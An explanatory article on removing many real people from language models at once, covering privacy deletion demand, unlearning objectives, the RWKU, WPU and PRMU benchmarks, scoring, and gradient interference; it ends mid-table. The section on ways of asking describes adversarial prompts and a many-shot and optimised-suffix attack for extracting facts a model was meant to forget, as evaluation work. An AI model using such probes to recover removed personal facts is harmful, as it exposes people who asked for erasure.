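# Removing many real people from a language model at once

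## What it means to remove many people from a model

A large language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the model learns facts about real people from a very large collection of documents, such as where they were born, what they wrote and which films they appeared in. Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen facts after training, without retraining the model from scratch. Most of the removal requests that researchers have studied concern particular passages of text, but a growing body of work concerns whole people. A *target* is a person whose facts the model is meant to lose, and *batch removal* means removing several targets together, in one training run or one edit.

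### Why a person has no record to delete

Deletion is easy to describe when each person has a separate record. California residents can use a state platform called DROP to ask more than 650 data brokers to delete their personal information. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *DROP FAQ* (2026) explains that the platform turns a resident's phone number, email address and other identifiers into a scrambled code. Each broker scrambles its own records in the same way and looks for matching codes to find the record to delete, leaving everyone else's unchanged.

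A language model stores what it learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The models in most of the experiments on this subject have between 3 and 8 billion weights, and the same weights are used to answer every question about every person. No group of weights is labeled "Stephen King", so there is no record to match to his name, and a change that spoils the model's answers about King can also spoil its answers about other people.

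Tracing a fact back to the training documents is hardly easier. In *RWKU*, a benchmark of 200 famous people, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) point out that a single fact may come from many places in the training data, and compare finding all of them to looking for a needle in a haystack. For example, book reviews, film listings and interviews with actors may all mention that Stephen King wrote "The Shining".

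If a developer could find every such text, the ideal result would be a model trained from scratch on everything else. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) describes retraining as the usual gold standard, but one that needs heavy computation and access to the whole training set. This is generally impractical for large language models. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) explains that evaluators then have no retrained model to compare with the altered one. They instead use a looser goal, that the model should lose the chosen content and keep all other content.

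One form of retraining takes less computation. The developer splits the data into parts before training and saves copies of the model trained on different parts. When a removal request arrives, the developer retrains from a saved copy that was not trained on the unwanted text. Qiu and colleagues note that this does not help with a model that has already finished training.

### What should go and what should stay

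Jin and colleagues illustrate the looser goal with an instruction to forget Stephen King, the target. Afterwards the model should no longer be able to name the author of "The Shining", but it should still be able to name Jack Nicholson as the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film. Nicholson's role is a *neighbour*, a person or fact closely related to the target that the model should not forget.

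*Locality* is how well knowledge of neighbours survives the removal. *Utility* is how well the model keeps its general abilities, such as answering exam questions or writing fluently. A model can lose one and keep the other. For example, it may pass the same exams as before but name the wrong actor for Jack Torrance. *Collapse* means that the model produces gibberish or fails at nearly everything. A collapsed model scores very well on forgetting, because a model that cannot write a sentence cannot name King's novels either. A forgetting score therefore needs to be read alongside a locality or utility score.

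The *forget set* holds texts or questions about the targets, and the *retain set* holds material that the model should handle as before. Researchers use both terms for training material and for test material. The difference matters because a developer might train a model to forget King using a generated biography, then test it with questions the biography doesn't cover. Success on the training texts alone would be little evidence of how the model handles those questions.

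The King example also shows that retraining and the looser goal are not quite the same. A page about the film is likely to name both the novelist and the leading actor, so a model that never saw a page mentioning King would have seen less about the film and might do worse on the Jack Torrance question. The looser goal is more demanding here because the model must lose one fact and keep another from the same sentence. Liu and colleagues use the term knowledge entanglement for targets and non-targets closely related in this way.

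Adding a target can move questions from the retain set to the forget set. If Nicholson also asks for removal, the question about Jack Torrance, which previously tested locality, now belongs in the forget set. The question of who directed the film still tests locality, now for both targets. A developer who draws up a separate retain set for each person and then pools them will train the model to keep facts that the same run is meant to remove.

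### The training objective

Most removals that change the weights follow a common pattern. In simplified notation, the objective that Liu and colleagues set out is:

L(θ) = F(θ) + λ · R(θ)

Here θ is all the weights of the model. F is the forget loss, an average over the forget set that falls as the model moves away from its old answers. R is the retain loss, the model's ordinary prediction error on the retain set. λ ≥ 0 determines how much retaining counts relative to forgetting, and a developer without a retain set uses λ = 0. Training adjusts θ to minimize the total L. In the King example, F falls as the model stops connecting him with "The Shining". If the retain set contains the fact about the actor, R stays low as long as the model still names the right one.

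For n targets with forget sets of equal size, pooling the sets gives:

L(θ) = (1/n) · [F₁(θ) + F₂(θ) + … + Fₙ(θ)] + λ · R(θ)

Each person now has a separate forget loss, but every term still depends on the same θ. The balance between the terms also changes. In a batch of 50, King's texts make up 2% of the forget loss instead of all of it. Adding the losses instead of averaging them restores King's full weight, but it also makes the total forget loss fifty times heavier against the same λ. A setting that worked for one person may therefore not work for fifty.

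The simplest choice for F is *gradient ascent*. Ordinary training lowers the loss on a text, which is the average of −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token given the tokens before it. Gradient ascent sets F to the negative of this loss, so lowering F makes the target texts less likely.

Suppose the model gives "Shining" a probability of 0.9 after the words "Stephen King wrote The". The loss on that token is about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01 it is 4.6, and at one in a million it is 13.8. The loss has no upper limit, so gradient ascent can keep raising it long after the answer has disappeared. The formula also doesn't specify what the model should produce instead. Liu and colleagues warn that the method is sensitive to its training settings and can end in collapse. Qiu and colleagues point out that simple objectives of this type also act on the many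 tokens in a forget text that have nothing to do with the target. Gradient ascent on a sentence about King also makes "wrote" and "the" less likely in that place, and the model needs those words everywhere.

Other methods change only F. Negative preference optimization (NPO) lowers a text's probability less forcefully as the text becomes unlikely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer invented facts about the target, and refusal tuning trains the model to answer "I do not know".

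### Three procedures for many requests

Suppose that fifty people ask for removal. A researcher can proceed in three ways, and their results are not interchangeable.

In *single-target removal*, the researcher takes a fresh copy of the original model for each person, removes that one person, and averages the scores over all the copies. For fifty people, this produces fifty models, each of which lacks one person and still holds the facts about the other forty-nine. Jin and colleagues' main results use single-target removal, averaged over 100 people.

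In batch removal, one run covers all fifty people and produces one model. Jin and colleagues also tried this with batches of 10 to 50 people. *PRMU* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that take images as well as text, uses batches of 50, 100 and 150 to simulate requests that arrive together.

In sequential removal, the researcher removes the first person, then removes the second from the resulting model, and so on. This also produces a single model, but the order of events matters. Liu and colleagues warn that a later removal or ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of texts) can weaken the model's general abilities and undo earlier removals.

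Single-target removal is a sound way to find out how hard one person is to remove, but a provider cannot use it for a second request. The provider serves one model to all its users, and the copy with King removed still answers questions about Nicholson. Once requests accumulate, the provider has to make several removals in the same weights. It would probably remove everyone requested so far in one batch, then later remove another batch from the resulting model.

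Official figures give some idea of how many people ask for deletion when they have the means. More than 550,000 Californians had signed up for DROP by the beginning of October 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 751,976 deletion requests from users worldwide in 2024, of which the company completed 739,248 in whole or in part. In Europe, erasure is among the data protection rights people exercise most often, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), which reports on a survey of 764 organisations.

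DROP requests go to data brokers, and OpenAI's figure counts users' requests about their own data, so neither measures how many people want to be removed from a model's weights. OpenAI answered its requests in less than 72 hours on average, and a provider could not retrain a large model for each request that quickly. Still, if even one in a thousand of OpenAI's deletion requests had called for a change to the weights, the year's total would have been about 750 people, five times the largest batch in PRMU.

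A provider would not have to grant every removal request. Under Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, a person needs one of six grounds for erasure, and an organisation can refuse under five exceptions. One exception, as the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) sets out, protects freedom of expression and information. It is likely to matter most for public figures. Researchers also test removal on public figures because, as Chen and colleagues explain, nobody can publish real private users' data for others to repeat the test. A model may have seen far less about the people who would apply for removal than about the famous people in these benchmarks.

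### Real people and invented people

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by inventing the people. The best-known example is TOFU, a 2024 benchmark of 200 fictitious authors with 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers fine-tune a model on these questions and answers, then try to remove some of the authors. They have a complete list of what the model learned about each author. Making a reference model without the removed authors also takes little compute, because they only have to repeat the fine-tuning.

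Real people offer neither advantage. Ma, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling Entity-Level Unlearning for Large Language Models*, stress that nobody can list in advance what a model holds about a real person, so the developer must first construct a forget set. They measured the effect of this step on TOFU, where they could check against the full list. They compared removal using the full list of 20 question-and-answer pairs about an author with removal using 20 pairs that the model generated when prompted with the author's name. Before removal, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model picked the correct answer out of several altered ones 65.5% of the time. Gradient ascent reduced this to 22.5% with the full list, but only to 43.3% with the generated pairs, because the generated questions missed much of what the model had learned about the author. Doubling the generated set to 40 pairs improved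 coverage only moderately and took about 36 rounds of prompting instead of 6. For most methods, a larger set also did more damage to utility.

Text generated by the model worked better than Wikipedia passages in the one comparison on real people. Jin and colleagues applied gradient ascent to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, once with descriptions the model had written and once with passages from Wikipedia. On a scale where 100 means full recall of the correct answers, the score on the targets fell from 79.6 to about 42 in both cases. The score on neighbours fell from 90.7 to 79.0 with the model's own text and to 68.1 with Wikipedia. The researchers concluded that removal works more efficiently with the model's own text. They suggest this may be because the Wikipedia passages contain much irrelevant material, while the generated text is probably closer to what the model remembers. But Wikipedia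 doesn't cover everything the model knows either, and the test covered only facts that the benchmark's builders had thought to ask about.

How a fact entered the model also seems to matter. Ma and colleagues compared celebrities a Llama 2 model knew from pretraining with invented people they had added by fine-tuning, using the same number of questions for each. When they removed a celebrity, knowledge of other celebrities declined about as much as the rest of the model's knowledge. When they removed an invented person, three of the five methods damaged knowledge of the other invented people clearly more than any other knowledge. Tests on invented people may therefore exaggerate the harm to others of the same kind. They may also miss harm to connected people, because an invented author has no leading actor or film director whose facts overlap with the author's. Ma and colleagues removed one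 person at a time, so their comparison doesn't show whether removing many at once would make the difference larger or smaller.

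## How tests on batches of real people are built and scored

To test a batch removal, researchers need people the model knows, text for training the removal, questions about the targets, and questions about other people the model should still know. Three benchmarks provide these for real people and include batch tests. RWKU, from Jin and colleagues, covers very famous people. WPU (Wikipedia Person Unlearning), from *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* by Yujian Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), covers little-known people. PRMU, from Chen and colleagues, mixes famous and obscure people and tests the model with photographs as well as text.

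| | RWKU | WPU | PRMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the benchmark | 200 | 100 | 1,080 |
| Popularity | Most viewed on Wikipedia | Under 2,000 page views a month | Three levels |
| Model used to check knowledge | Llama 3 8B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 32B |
| Training text | Written by the model | Wikipedia page | Written by the model |
| Neighbours | Subjects linked from the person's page | Subjects linked from the person's page | Five most similar people |
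| Batches | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 | 2, 20, 100 | 50, 100, 150 |

### Choosing the people

Jin and colleagues took a public ranking of the most famous people of all time, matched the names to Wikipedia pages, and kept the 200 people with the most page views. Most models are trained on a great deal of text about people this famous, so the same targets can be used for many models. To check this, the researchers measured how often Phi-2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 continued a passage with its exact original words. The models did this more often for passages about the 200 people than for passages from little-viewed Wikipedia pages, from pages too new to be in the training data, or from C4, a large public collection of web text.

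WPU deliberately leaves out famous people. Liu and colleagues drew names from Wikidata, the database that accompanies Wikipedia, and kept only people whose page averaged fewer than 2,000 views a month. They reasoned that facts about a celebrity appear in many documents and connect to many other subjects, which makes removal impractical without damaging the model. One of their targets is Wilhelm Wattenbach, a German historian born in 1819, who is probably more typical than Stephen King of the people who would apply for removal. But leaving out famous people also makes the test easier, because the researchers expected them to be the hardest to remove cleanly.

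Chen and colleagues sampled people from Pantheon, a popularity ranking of public figures. They set quotas for 20 occupations and took roughly equal shares from three levels of popularity. They also aimed for gender balance and a wide range of nationalities. PRMU contains the 1,080 people who remained after a check of what a model knew about them.

### Checking what the model knows

A question can show whether a removal worked only if the model could answer it beforehand. All three groups build their questions in much the same way. One language model reads material about the person and writes questions with answers. A second model answers the questions without seeing the material, and the researchers keep only the ones it gets right.

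For RWKU, GPT-4 wrote the questions from Wikipedia passages, Llama 3 8B answered them, and the researchers checked the surviving questions by hand. For WPU, GPT-4 wrote 20 questions per person. Liu and colleagues kept a question if the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored above 0.7 on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap, and kept a person if at least four of that person's questions passed. For PRMU, GPT-5.4 wrote questions from Wikidata and Wikipedia, and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL answered them.

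A check of this type only covers the model it was run on, so a removal score means little without the same model's starting score. Jin and colleagues also tested Phi-3 Mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters, which scored 51.8 on the questions about targets before any removal, compared with 79.6 for Llama 3 8B. A score of 45 after removal would therefore be a large drop for Llama 3 and a small one for Phi-3. PRMU has a similar gap, because its check used a model about four times the size of the models in the removal experiments. Chen and colleagues chose one fixed model so that the questions would be the same for every method and model. On text questions about the batch of 150, Qwen3-VL 8B starts at 0.777 out of 1 and Qwen2.5-VL 7B at 0.606.

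The tests also differ in how much evidence they provide about each person. RWKU has 13,131 questions and other prompts about its targets, or about 66 per person. PRMU has 50,649 text prompts and 41,303 image prompts, or about 47 and 38 per person. WPU has only 476 questions for 100 people, or fewer than five each. That is enough for an average over a large batch, but for a person with four questions, one changed answer moves the score by 25 points.

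### Where the training text comes from

RWKU and PRMU test *corpus-free removal*, in which the developer starts with only the model and the target's name. RWKU adds a short description to distinguish people with the same name, and PRMU adds a photograph. The model itself then writes the training text. Jin and colleagues justify this approach partly on privacy grounds, because feeding private documents back into the model during removal could leak them a second time.

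What the model has to write depends on the unlearning method. In RWKU, it writes descriptions of the target for gradient ascent and NPO. For DPO it also writes invented descriptions, and for refusal tuning it writes questions about the target, which the researchers pair with a refusal. PRMU provides ready-made biographies, single facts, and question-and-answer pairs for each person.

In RWKU, the model's own text worked better than Wikipedia for removing one person at a time. Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison using gradient ascent on a batch of 150 people in Qwen3-VL 8B. The score on text questions about the targets fell from 0.777 to 0.593 with the model's text and to 0.624 with Wikipedia. The score on neighbours fell from 0.752 to 0.585 with the model's text and to 0.571 with Wikipedia. The advantage of the model's text is small, but it is in the same direction as in RWKU.

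The form of the training text made a larger difference. Training on question-and-answer pairs alone lowered the targets' score to 0.575, while training on biographies alone lowered it only to 0.649. The question-and-answer pairs also did more harm to neighbours, lowering their score to 0.571, compared with 0.629 for biographies. Part of the effect may be due to the test also consisting of questions.

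WPU supplies each target's Wikipedia page, averaging about 1,110 tokens, as training text. The page mixes facts about the target with facts about other subjects, and the task is to make the model forget only the facts about the target. Liu and colleagues call this targeted unlearning. It is more like a removal request with a document attached than one that gives only a name.

The benchmarks also differ in the data they provide for retaining knowledge. RWKU has no retain set for training, so gradient ascent in Jin and colleagues' experiments uses the forget loss alone (λ = 0 in the training objective). In WPU, gradient ascent and NPO both include ordinary training on the Wikipedia pages of 100 people who are not in the test. For *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), Singh, Müller and colleagues assembled a retain set for RWKU from texts about ten people outside the batch, because several of the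 methods they compared need one. "Gradient ascent" may therefore refer to different procedures in different benchmarks.

### Who counts as a neighbour

In RWKU, neighbours come from the links on the target's Wikipedia page. Jin and colleagues narrowed the linked subjects by popularity and with the help of GPT-4, then built 11,379 neighbour prompts the same way as the prompts about targets.

WPU also uses links, but it separates two types of retained knowledge. The 1,826 *hard-retain* questions concern subjects linked from a target's page. Wattenbach's page, for example, mentions the town of Rantzau as his birthplace. GPT-4 was told to write questions that can be answered without knowing about Wattenbach, such as which region Rantzau is in. The 493 *general-retain* questions concern 100 of the most viewed people on Wikipedia, such as Elon Musk, and are the same for every target.

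The split matters because a method that lowers the probability of every sentence on Wattenbach's page also lowers the probability of the facts about Rantzau. This would probably not show up in questions about Musk. The hard-retain set grows with the batch, from about 37 questions for two people to all 1,826 for a hundred people.

PRMU chooses neighbours by similarity. For each target, Chen and colleagues compute a score for every candidate:

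s = N₁ + N₂ − ΔN₃ − ΔN₄ + N₅

N₁ is 1 if the two people have the same occupation and 0 otherwise, and N₂ does the same for nationality. ΔN₃ is the distance between their birth years and ΔN₄ is the distance between their popularity scores, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1. N₅, which also lies between 0 and 1, is the similarity of their photographs according to CLIP, a model that turns images into lists of numbers. The five candidates with the highest scores become the target's neighbours.

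Suppose Stephen King is the target. Another American novelist with a birth-year distance of 0.1, a popularity distance of 0.2 and a photo similarity of 0.6 would score 1 + 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 2.3. Jack Nicholson, who has a different occupation and corresponding values of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, would score 0 + 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0.6 = 1.4. The novelist would rank higher, even though Nicholson starred in a film of one of King's books and the novelist may have no connection with King.

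A good locality score in PRMU therefore means that the model can still answer questions about people who resemble the target. In RWKU and WPU, the questions are about subjects that appear on the target's own page, so a removal could pass one test and fail the other. PRMU also has a set of unrelated people, which lets researchers check whether a removal damages the model's knowledge of similar people more than its knowledge of unrelated ones.

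### Ways of asking for the same fact

RWKU has three types of prompt about each target. The 3,268 *fill-in-the-blank* prompts are sentences from Wikipedia with one piece of information missing, which the model has to supply. Another 2,879 are ordinary questions. The remaining 6,984 are *adversarial* prompts, designed to draw out an answer that the model no longer gives to a plain question.

Jin and colleagues use nine types of adversarial prompt. Some change the instructions, for example by ordering the model to answer, adding an agreeable phrase after the question, or telling the model to play a historian. Others supply help, such as background on the target, a solved question about the same person, or a list of possible answers. Others translate the question into French, German or Spanish, or replace a name with an alias. A reverse query describes the target and asks who the person is.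 PRMU has 14 styles, including one that chains together clues from a person's biography. For its image prompts, researchers show the model a photograph and ask for the person's identity or a fact about them.

WPU tests two stronger attacks. In the first, Liu and colleagues place up to 100 normally answered questions about other people before the question about the target, so that the model continues the pattern. In the second, they add numerical inputs after the question and adjust them until the model begins its answer with an agreeable phrase. An ordinary chatbot user could try the first, but the second requires access to the model's internals.

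The type of prompt can decide whether a removal looks successful. Refusal tuning on one person at a time reduced Llama 3 8B's score on ordinary questions from 76.4 to 13.4, but its score on fill-in-the-blank prompts only from 85.9 to 72.7. The training examples were questions, and the model seems to have learned to refuse questions without losing the facts. Multiple-choice questions can be even less sensitive, because a model that no longer produces an answer may still pick it from a list. Gradient ascent on PRMU's batch of 150 reduced Qwen3-VL 8B's score on open text questions from 0.777 to 0.593, but its multiple-choice accuracy only from 0.946 to 0.943.

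RWKU also includes membership inference attacks, which test whether a passage was in a model's training data without requiring the model to answer a question. The simplest version uses the model's loss on the passage. After a thorough removal, the loss should be clearly higher on passages about the target than on unrelated passages. For the original Llama 3 8B, the loss was 226.7 on passages about the target and 230.4 on unrelated ones. After refusal tuning, these figures were 222.7 and 226.6, so the passages about the target had not become less likely. Singh and colleagues consider this type of test less reliable than the others, because the loss can change with the scaling of the model's output or the wording of the passage even if the model's knowledge stays the same.

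### ROUGE-L recall

All three benchmarks use ROUGE-L recall to score written answers. It compares the model's answer with a reference answer:

ROUGE-L recall = (words in the longest shared sequence) / (words in the reference answer)

The shared words must appear in the same order in both texts, but other words may come between them. The score runs from 0 to 1, or from 0 to 100 in RWKU. Researchers want it low for targets and high for neighbours. It takes little computation and gives the same result every time, but it measures how closely the wording matches rather than whether the answer is true.

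Singh and colleagues illustrate the problem using a question about the capital of France, with the reference answer "The capital of France is Paris". They scored three possible answers with ROUGE-L recall and with a *judge*, a second language model that decides whether an answer is correct.

| Model's answer | ROUGE-L recall | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France. | 0.50 | Correct |
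| Of France, Paris is the capital. | 0.17 | Correct |
| The capital of France is Marseille. | 0.83 | Wrong |

The third answer has five of the reference's six words, and only the word that matters is wrong. If the aim were to remove this fact, ROUGE-L would suggest that removal had nearly succeeded in the model giving the second answer and had failed in the model giving the third. The judge's scores would suggest the opposite in both cases.

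Short reference answers reduce the problem. If the reference were just "Paris", all three answers would receive the right score. The reference answers to WPU's questions about targets average about five tokens, and Liu and colleagues argue that ROUGE therefore measures correctness well enough. The reference answers to their hard-retain questions are longer, at about 15 tokens, so wording affects the score more.

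Even with short names, the formula above can give partial credit to a wrong answer. In *Machine Unlearning for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) asked an altered model who played the main role in "Enter the Dragon". The model answered Bruce Willis instead of Bruce Lee, which earns half marks because "Bruce" matches.

### Worst-case accuracy

Singh and colleagues replace ROUGE-L with a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which sees the question, the reference answer and the tested model's response, and replies yes or no. To ask for each fact in several ways, they have three small language models each write three paraphrases of the question, nine in total. They also ask each paraphrase again after three questions and answers from the retain set, which encourages the tested model to answer instead of refusing.

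For m facts, let cᵢⱼ be 1 if the judge accepts the model's answer to wording j of fact i, and 0 if it doesn't. *Worst-case accuracy* is then:

W = (1/m) · Σᵢ maxⱼ cᵢⱼ

Under worst-case scoring, a fact counts as forgotten only if the model fails on every wording. If the model gets eight paraphrases wrong and one right, its average accuracy on that fact is 11%, but the fact still counts as fully known. Singh and colleagues defend this strictness by arguing that someone who asks for their data to be removed wants nobody to be able to recover it, whatever the wording.

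The change made removals in RWKU look much less complete. On ordinary questions, the worst-case score was 6 to 28 percentage points higher than the score from a single wording, depending on the method. In one comparison on a batch of ten people, gradient ascent combined with training on a retain set scored 1.6 out of 100 on ROUGE-L, and JensUn, Singh and colleagues' own method, scored 1.8. Their worst-case scores were 22.1 and 6.1. Even so, none of the six methods in the comparison moved more than one place in the ranking.

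Worst-case accuracy can also overstate what a model knows, because each extra wording gives it another chance to guess. Suppose a model with no knowledge of a person guesses the right answer 5% of the time. With nine independent guesses, it would be right at least once 37% of the time (1 − 0.95⁹). Answers to paraphrases are usually alike, so the real effect should be smaller, but facts such as nationality are easy to guess. Researchers could measure how much of the score comes from guessing by testing a model trained without the person, but they don't have such a model for real people.

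The judge seems fairly dependable. Six people checked 360 of its verdicts and agreed with nearly all of them. However, they saw each verdict before assessing it, which may have made them more likely to agree. The questions were also about historical events such as the Salem witch trials, not the people in RWKU. Replacing the judge with a newer Gemini model changed scores on those questions by at most one point.

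Singh and colleagues score neighbours more leniently than targets, using average accuracy on the original RWKU wording. For a batch of ten, the original Phi-3 model has a worst-case accuracy of 78.6% on questions about targets and an average accuracy of 60.8% on questions about neighbours. This doesn't mean that the model knew the targets better, because the two scores are on different scales.

### Scoring everything else

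Liu and colleagues score models in WPU on five criteria: whether the model forgets the target, retains other knowledge, writes sensible responses about the target, says it doesn't know instead of inventing facts, and withstands the two attacks. GPT-4 does much of the scoring, such as rating from 1 to 3 how well a response protects the target's facts.

When a criterion has several measures, the researchers combine them using the harmonic mean, which stays low if any one of them is low. For example, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.5 but a harmonic mean of 0.18. The main charts then show each result as a percentage of the best result among the methods, so a method can score 100 and still be far from perfect.

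RWKU measures utility with tests of general knowledge, reasoning, truthfulness, trivia and fluency. The general-knowledge test, MMLU, is multiple choice. Its score depends only on which option the model assigns the highest probability, so a model that can't write can still do well. After Singh and colleagues used gradient ascent to try to remove a batch of ten people from Phi-3, the model scored 57.2% on MMLU, not far below its original 63.4%. But when a judge compared its written responses with the original model's, it scored 0.01, where 0.5 means equally good.

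### How many people one model has lost

A benchmark is a pool of people that researchers draw batches from, so it can contain many more people than they removed from any one model. PRMU has 1,080 people, but its largest batch contains 150 of them, or about 14%. RWKU has 200 people and a largest batch of 50. WPU is the smallest of the three benchmarks, with 100 people, but its largest batch includes all of them and is twice the size of RWKU's largest.

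Studies that use the same benchmark can also use different procedures. Lee and colleagues tested removal in masked diffusion models, which fill in many missing tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. They removed the first ten people in RWKU one at a time and averaged the results. Singh and colleagues removed ten people in RWKU from the same model, and later tried twenty. Both studies could truthfully describe their results as "RWKU, ten targets", even though Lee and colleagues never removed all ten people from one model.

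Batches also give fewer independent results. Removing 100 people one at a time produces 100 runs to average, while removing them together produces one. Liu and colleagues averaged over five pairs for their batches of two, but the benchmark has only 100 people, so only one batch of 100 is possible. Jin and colleagues used a fixed random seed (the number that determines the random choices in training) and reported no error bars, so their study doesn't show how much a batch's results would vary from run to run.

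Comparisons between batch sizes need similar care. In PRMU, the batch of 150 contains everyone in the batch of 100, which contains everyone in the batch of 50. This limits differences in who is being removed, but Qwen3-VL 8B didn't answer text questions about the three groups equally well to begin with. Its starting scores were 0.666 for 50 people, 0.680 for 100 and 0.777 for 150.

In WPU, the amount of training per person depends on the size of the batch. Liu and colleagues trained on each page ten times for batches of 2 and 20 people, but only twice for the batch of 100. They processed two pages per weight update for the smallest batch and 20 for the others, so all three settings come to ten updates if each page counts as one training example. Weaker removal in the batch of 100 could therefore come from fewer passes per person as well as from the larger number of people.

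## How removals act on one another in shared weights

In a batch removal, a training step that raises the model's loss on Stephen King also changes its loss on Jack Nicholson, whether he is another target or someone the model should remember. *Interference* is the effect that removing one target has on a neighbour or on the removal of another target. For a single step of gradient ascent, a short calculation shows how large this effect is, whether it helps or harms, and how it grows with the number of people.

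### One step of gradient ascent

Let Lᵢ be the model's loss on the texts about person i. The gradient gᵢ is a list with one number for each weight, and each number is the rate at which Lᵢ rises as that weight increases. Gradient ascent on n targets adds their gradients together and moves the weights by a small multiple of the total, the step size η:

θ′ = θ + η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ)

The effect on any other loss comes from multiplying the change in each weight by that loss's own rate for the same weight, then adding up the results. This operation is the dot product, written a·b. For a small step, the loss on target j rises by about

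η · (|gⱼ|² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ gᵢ·gⱼ)

where |gⱼ|² is the dot product of gⱼ with itself. The loss on a retained person r rises by about

η · Σᵢ gᵢ·gᵣ

The term |gⱼ|² is the effect of the target's own texts and is never negative. The other terms are interference and can have either sign. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) derive the same approximation in *Confess What You Know* for a forget set and any other set of texts.

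Suppose a model had only three weights, with a gradient of (2, 1, 0) for King and (0, 1, 2) for Nicholson. Only the second weight affects both losses, so the dot product of the gradients is 1. A step on King's texts with η = 0.01 raises the loss on King by 0.05 and the loss on Nicholson by 0.01. The increase for Nicholson helps slightly to remove him if he is also a target, but it is damage if he is meant to stay.

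If the gradient for Nicholson were (0, −1, 2), the product would be −1, and the step on King would lower the loss on Nicholson by 0.01. That would make Nicholson harder to remove if he were a target, but would help preserve what the model knows about him if he were meant to be kept. A positive product therefore makes it easier to remove a group of people together, but it also means that removing some of them does more damage to what the model knows about anyone in the group who should be kept.

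### Why damage grows faster than forgetting

As a hypothetical example, suppose that every person's gradient has length 1 and that the gradients of any two people, targets or not, have a dot product of 0.04, making them nearly perpendicular (about 88 degrees apart). With n targets, one step raises each target's loss by η · (1 + 0.04(n − 1)) and each retained person's loss by η · 0.04n.

| Targets in the batch | Rise in a target's loss, divided by η | Rise in a retained person's loss, divided by η | Damage divided by forgetting |
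|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.36 | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 2.96 | 2.00 | 0.68 |
| 150 | 6.96 | 6.00 | 0.86 |

Removing one person from the model affects a retained person 4% as much as it affects the target. This rises to 86% when 150 people are removed, even though no two people have become more alike.

Each person's gradient consists of a small part that everyone shares, with length 0.2, and a large part specific to that person, with length about 0.98. The shared parts all point the same way, so in a batch of 150 their lengths add up to 30. The specific parts are at right angles to one another, so their combined length is only about 12. The two totals are equal at 24 people, and beyond that the shared total is larger.

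Only the shared part of the step affects a retained person's loss. A target's loss also responds to that target's own private part, which the step contains only once. The private part contributes 0.96 of a total effect of 1.00 when there is one target, and 0.96 of 6.96 when there are 150, because the shared part grows from 0.04 to 6.00.

The ratio of damage to forgetting is higher for neighbours than for unrelated people, but the gap nearly closes in a large batch. Suppose a neighbour has a product of 0.3 with one target and 0.04 with each of the others. If only that target is removed, the ratio is 0.30 for the neighbour and 0.04 for an unrelated person. In a batch of 150, it is 0.90 for the neighbour and 0.86 for the unrelated person. A test that compares neighbours with unrelated people could therefore find a wide gap after single-target removal and almost none after a batch.

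The result also depends on the products having the same sign, because their average affects the total more than their typical size does. If each product were +0.04 or −0.04 with equal chance, most of the effects on a retained person would cancel, and the total from 150 targets would typically be about 0.5 instead of 6.

### Averaged losses and retain losses

Averaging the forget losses, as the pooled training objective does, divides each person's term by n, the number of people being removed, so each term contributes less to the update. In the illustration, one step on the averaged loss raises a retained person's loss by 0.04η for any n, but the increase in a target's loss falls from 1.00η for one person to 0.14η for 10, 0.06η for 50 and 0.05η for 150.

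Averaging the losses doesn't change the ratio of damage to forgetting, because it divides both by the same number. A batch of 150 would need about 22 steps to raise each target's loss as far as one step of single-target removal does. By then the damage to a retained person would be 0.86η, as the table implies. With summed losses, one step raises each target's loss seven times as far as a single-target step does. A training schedule copied from single-target removal may therefore stop too early with averaged losses and go too far with summed ones.

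This difference is less clear in practice. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses AdamW, which scales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradient and so largely cancels a constant factor such as n. It also limits the length of the gradient and uses 16 question-and-answer pairs per step, so one step may cover only some of the targets.

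Adding a retain loss changes the ratio itself. If gR is the average gradient of the retain set, the step becomes:

θ′ = θ + η · (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ − λ · gR)

In the illustration, the loss on a retained person outside the retain set now rises by η · 0.04(n − λ), and the loss on a target rises by η · (0.96 + 0.04(n − λ)). When λ = n, the retained person's loss does not change, while the target's loss still rises by 0.96η. The retain texts cancel the shared part of the step, so they also protect people they don't mention.

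With summed forget losses, λ = 1 lowers the damage from a batch of 150 only from 6.00 to 5.96, so λ has to match the batch size n. With averaged losses, λ = 1 is enough for any batch size. Neither choice fully protects the neighbour with a product of 0.3, whose damage would still be 0.26 in the summed case. Protecting that person would require retain texts about them or about very similar people.

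### Many steps and changing gradients

A removal takes many steps, and the gradients change after each one. Kim and colleagues present the formula to predict the direction and relative size of effects in a single step, not the outcome of a whole run. In their experiment, they recomputed the gradients at every step.

If a model had fully finished learning its training data, its average gradient over that data would be zero, because otherwise another training step would improve it. The people in the data could not then all share a common gradient direction, as they do in the illustration. Removals can still cause damage, because the first steps move the weights away from the point where the loss is lowest. The loss on retained texts then starts to rise as the weights move further in the same direction, and later steps do harm that the original gradients didn't predict.

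The experiment by Kim and colleagues shows such a pattern. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on the invented authors in TOFU, then used gradient ascent to remove five facts about each of 20 authors. The table gives the average probability of the correct answers.

| Step | Facts to be forgotten | Facts about retained authors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 12 | 0.921 | 0.991 |
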